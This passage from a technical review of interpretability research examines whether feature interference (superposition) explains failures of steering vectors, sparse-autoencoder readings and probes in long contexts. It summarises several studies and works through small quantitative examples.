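No published study appears to have varied only the overlaps between features in a long context. Lu and colleagues come closest, but they used overlaps to predict errors on short commands. The other evidence comes from studies that move a steering direction, a feature or a question from one setting to another and measure how the result changes. These studies show how far off a prediction can be, but none of them isolates interference, because other things always change along with the overlaps.

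### Does a longer context activate more features at one position?

Context length affects a reading most if longer contexts also activate more features at each position. Nobody seems to have published counts of active features by token position over long contexts, so the evidence on whether they do is indirect.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that dictionaries reconstruct later tokens less well, and suggests that the residual stream may have more features there. *Gemma Scope* (2024) measures reconstruction error by position in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features. The error starts near zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it keeps rising until about 100 tokens, then hardly changes. For MLP outputs, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. If the error follows the number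 of active features, a position in a 10,000-token document has few more active features than one in a long paragraph. But these curves describe what one layer adds, while the residual stream accumulates the outputs of all earlier layers.

Reconstruction error is a poor substitute for a count of active features because it also depends on how the dictionary was trained. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* discusses a dictionary that was trained on contexts of 128 tokens and fails on longer ones. The dictionary's training data did not include the vectors that encode later positions, so it cannot reconstruct them and has not learned to remove their interference with other features. Its error can therefore jump after token 128 even if the number of active features stays the same.

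The best evidence that crowding grows with length comes from *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which activations vary from one text to another. It rose steadily with position in two language models but stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics did not change over time. Lubana and colleagues treat it as an approximation of how many concepts are needed to explain the activations. But it could also rise if each text activated the same number of features and those features came from a larger set. After two tokens, texts differ mainly in those two words, whereas after 500 they can also differ in topic and style.

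Counting a dictionary's active features would be more direct, but many dictionaries keep a fixed number of features active at every token, so the count cannot change. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares contexts of 128 to about 2,000 tokens using a Pythia-160M dictionary that always keeps 32 features active. The comparison can show a change in reconstruction error but not in the number of active features.

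When the number of active features can vary, it differs between tokens. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), most tokens activate about the same number of features, while the marker at the start of each sequence forms a separate, lower peak at about ten. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that more frequent word sequences activate fewer features. A clean prompt may therefore activate few features because its wording is familiar, not because it is short.

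Crowding also depends on how long features stay active. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found that dictionary features persist over longer spans of text in deeper layers. Suppose that two features become active at each token and that each lasts 25 tokens on average, with a constant chance of ending at any token. The expected number of active features after t tokens is then about 50(1 − e^(−t/25)), which gives 32 after 25 tokens and 49 after 100. If features in a deeper layer start at the same rate but last 250 tokens on average, the count reaches only 165 after 100 tokens and eventually levels off at about 500. Crowding could therefore keep growing in deep layers long after it has leveled off in early ones.

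Persistence also makes the activations at nearby positions similar. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations of the 500 preceding tokens account for up to 80% of the variance at a position. By comparison, 500 random directions would account for about 12% at a width of 4,096.

The first token of a sequence can distort comparisons between short and long contexts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that in most layers, the first token's activation vector is generally more than ten times as long as those at other positions. If the first token's vector has length 20 and all others have length 1, the average length is 2.9 in a ten-token prompt and 1.02 in a 1,000-token document, even though the other tokens' vectors are the same length in both.

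A few extreme tokens can substantially change measured reconstruction error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that removing 0.82% of the tokens in one layer raised the fraction of variance left unexplained from 0.23 to 0.33. In another layer, removing 0.80% lowered it from 1.10 to 0.21.

A direct test could use Dhara and Sheth's design and count the active features at the same tokens for each length of added text. The test would need a dictionary that allows the count to vary and was trained on contexts at least as long as those in the test. Until someone publishes such measurements, researchers have to measure k in the target context instead of inferring it from the number of tokens.

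### Steering directions on new inputs

A steering direction that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. Braun (2025) studied this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and activations for answers that do not. Steering was more reliable when the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector.

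Low agreement between the individual differences does not by itself indicate superposition, because other features can lower the agreement without overlapping with the intended direction. Suppose each difference consists of one unit of the intended direction and r units of unrelated content that is orthogonal to it and varies from pair to pair. Each difference's cosine with the intended direction is then 1/√(1 + r²), which is 0.71 for r = 1 and 0.32 for r = 3. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents some behaviours.

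Braun also built the vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and their success was correlated across behaviours. This is weak evidence that overlaps are not the main cause of failure. Different directions overlap with different features, so failures caused by those overlaps should have varied more between prompt types. But the vectors may share a component that produces most of their effect, and that component's overlaps would then affect all of them.

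Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested whether steering vectors still work when the task changes. They made vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as formal tone and rhyming structure, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They derived the vectors from responses to short prompts, such as one about improving one's public speaking. They then applied them in 125 summarisation tasks and 100 email-writing tasks, in which the model also had to read a source document. The strength of many styles changed considerably, and more of them weakened in summaries than in emails. In both models, second-person narration and header-based structure transferred poorly, while tweet style became much stronger.

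The size of these changes is hard to interpret because the scoring changed along with the task. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short prompts from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o scored the writing tasks from −2 to 2. The scores on the short prompts are also a best case, because Subbiah and colleagues had chosen each vector's layer and strength on prompts of that kind. The study shows that steering depends on the setting, but it does not separate the effects of the source document, the kind of writing and the scoring.

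Seeing the same failures in two models does not show what caused them either, because separately trained networks can arrange their features in similar ways and so share the same interference. Olah and colleagues saw this in some toy models.

Subbiah and colleagues also combined up to four vectors. The styles weakened as they added vectors, with every method they tried. One method averages the vectors, so each of four vectors has only a quarter of its usual strength. Another first makes the vectors orthogonal, which removes the overlaps between them. The styles weakened with this method too, so overlaps among the steering vectors cannot be the only cause. The orthogonal vectors can still overlap with the model's other features, and making them orthogonal changes the vectors themselves.

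### The same vector in several settings

Swapping vectors between settings shows more clearly whether the vector or the context determines the effect. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using vectors meant to make a model's reasoning mention a hint from its prompt. They tested Gemma-3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen-3.5 9B on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with four kinds of hint on one of the sets. Each combination had 129 to 165 test questions, and the added vector always had the same length in the main results.

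The vectors reliably increased mentions of the hint only in Gemma-3 12B. For one kind of hint, mentions rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a set of exam questions, 10 points on the reasoning tasks of BBH, and 6 points on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. The 26-point increase is clear, but the 6-point increase could be noise, because the standard error would be about 3.6 points if 20% of 150 answers changed in either direction.

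Nguyen and colleagues found that a vector's effect depended more on where they applied it than on where they had trained it. On GPQA, a vector trained on one kind of hint worked about as well on another kind as the vector trained on that kind. When they swapped vectors between settings, a vector's effect correlated with the usual effect in the test setting but not in the training setting. Four methods of constructing the vector also gave similar results, raising mentions on MMLU by 24 to 28 points.

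Saturation does not explain the difference between settings. Mentions by Gemma-3 12B rose from 62% to 89% on MMLU, and from 47% to 54% on GPQA when averaged over the four kinds of hint. On the log-odds scale, which allows for rates already close to 0 or 100%, the increases are 1.6 and 0.28, a proportionally larger gap than in percentage points.

These results agree with the earlier patching results on interaction, but they do not show that overlaps caused the difference, because the question sets also differ in subject, difficulty and format. Researchers can infer little about the size of a vector's effect in other settings from a successful test in the setting where they built it, and a vector that fails that test may still work elsewhere. In Qwen-3.5 9B, for example, vectors trained on MMLU and BBH had almost no effect on those sets but still increased mentions on GPQA.

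### A vector from context and the context itself

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, compared steering vectors taken from shorter and longer contexts. After a language model reads "I gave a book to her", it becomes more likely to reuse that sentence structure instead of the one in "I gave her a book". Zhou and colleagues placed either one or seven sentences with the same verb and structure before a target sentence and recorded the activation at the target's verb. They then added the average of these activations at the verb of a new sentence with no context. In Llama-2-13B, vectors from seven context sentences shifted the model's predictions more strongly toward the repeated structure than vectors from one did.

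This is an effect of context length, but not of crowding with unrelated features. All the added sentences had the same structure, so they gave the model more evidence for that structure. The number of sentences also affected only how the vector was made, since Zhou and colleagues always tested the vector on a sentence without context.

Adding the vector also failed to reproduce an important effect of real context. In earlier work with real context sentences, a structure influenced the next sentence more when it was unusual for its verb. The added vectors instead had larger effects when the verb and structure usually occur together. A researcher who used them to predict which verbs have the strongest influence in real text would get the order wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a fixed vector captures the state a context leaves behind but not how the model updates while reading it. This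 explanation does not require feature directions to overlap.

### Similar features with different effects

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used public sparse dictionaries for Llama 3.1 to repeat earlier demonstrations by Anthropic. They could extract features and steer with single ones, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also found it difficult to distinguish features with similar themes.

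A false reading is not enough to identify interference, as the coffee feature in their title illustrates. A coffee feature could appear active on text about coffins because directions overlap, because the two words share letters, or because a dictionary direction mixes two of the model's features. Sensitivity to strength is also ambiguous, since Anthropic had set a feature to five times its maximum natural strength in one of the original demonstrations.

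Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that have different effects despite nearly identical usual descriptions. Both are active on the word "green" and directly promote tokens related to green. When a prompt asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. When a prompt asked for the code for green, inhibiting it changed the answer to the code for blue.

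The second feature's function is to help produce colour codes, and the question about grass did not ask for one. A researcher who had tested the feature only on that question would have concluded that it has no effect, even though nothing had distorted its effect there.

To test whether connections to later features help predict such differences, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. The language model Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. Anthropic converted the correct feature's rank to a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last), on which random guessing would average 0.5. The average was 0.446 when Opus was given the tokens each feature directly promotes and examples of text that activates it, and improved to 0.355 when Opus was also given each feature's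 main downstream connections, ranked by TWERA.

In a group of four, that improvement would move the correct feature from an average rank of 2.3 to 2.1, where guessing would give 2.5. The gain is small and comes from only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Each group also contained exactly one feature with an effect by design, so the results do not show how often a feature's description predicts its effect.

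### Long inputs with and without competition

Long inputs also cause problems for monitoring tools. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that classifiers trained on the activations of short inputs generalise poorly to long ones. Long inputs usually differ from short ones in content too, so this result does not establish whether length or content is responsible.

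Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effects of length and competition in a simple retrieval task. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about that code. Liu surrounded the statement with either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or other statements in the same format, keeping the length and the position of the correct statement fixed. Some of the competing statements gave a different code for the same word.

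In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding about 32,000 tokens of random numbers to the prompt lowered the log-probability of the correct code by a median of only 0.004 nats. Adding competing statements of the same total length lowered it by 4.76 nats, so the code became about 117 times less probable.

Most of the damage came from direct conflicts. The table gives the average loss in nats for five models in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens.

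| Model | No conflicting statement | At least one conflicting statement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.06 | 2.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | 3.24 |

These conflicts come from the content of the added text, not from interference between overlapping feature directions. A statement that gives another code for the river is a real alternative answer, and it would compete for attention even if all feature directions were orthogonal. Similarly, a feature's effect could shrink in a long document because the document contains contrary information. Researchers should therefore check whether the added text bears on the output being measured before they attribute the change to superposition.

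The results with neutral text are more informative about interference between positions. The median loss in Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at or below 0.006 nats from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens for all three kinds of neutral text, and accuracy stayed between 96% and 100%. Random words should activate many unrelated features at positions the model can attend to, so the loss should have grown with length if overlaps often made those positions look like the correct statement. In this task, the correct statement seems to have had a large enough advantage over the noise for the model to find it. The result doesn't show how crowding at a single position affects a feature, because the added text may have activated few extra features where the model produced its answer.

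Liu also measured the attention from the final token of the question to the correct statement, using the eight heads that attended to it most in the short prompt. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the context length explained only 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. This resembles the earlier example of a unit with a threshold. But Liu did not change the attention directly, so the association does not prove that lower attention caused the loss. In contexts without conflicts, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance.

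One common way to control for length is to hide neutral text from attention but keep the gap in position numbers. When Liu did this, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 percentage points of accuracy at 32,000 tokens, but none when the same text was visible. Visible neutral text is therefore a safer control in a feature test.

The finding that length is nearly harmless may not hold far beyond this task. One of the five models, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 nats with 2,048 tokens of neutral text. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 59.1% to 57.5% accuracy with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, but to 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. No model in the retrieval task had more than three billion parameters. Liu also measured the probability of the right answer, not the effect of changing a feature, and a context that leaves the answer intact can still change how much a single feature contributes to it.
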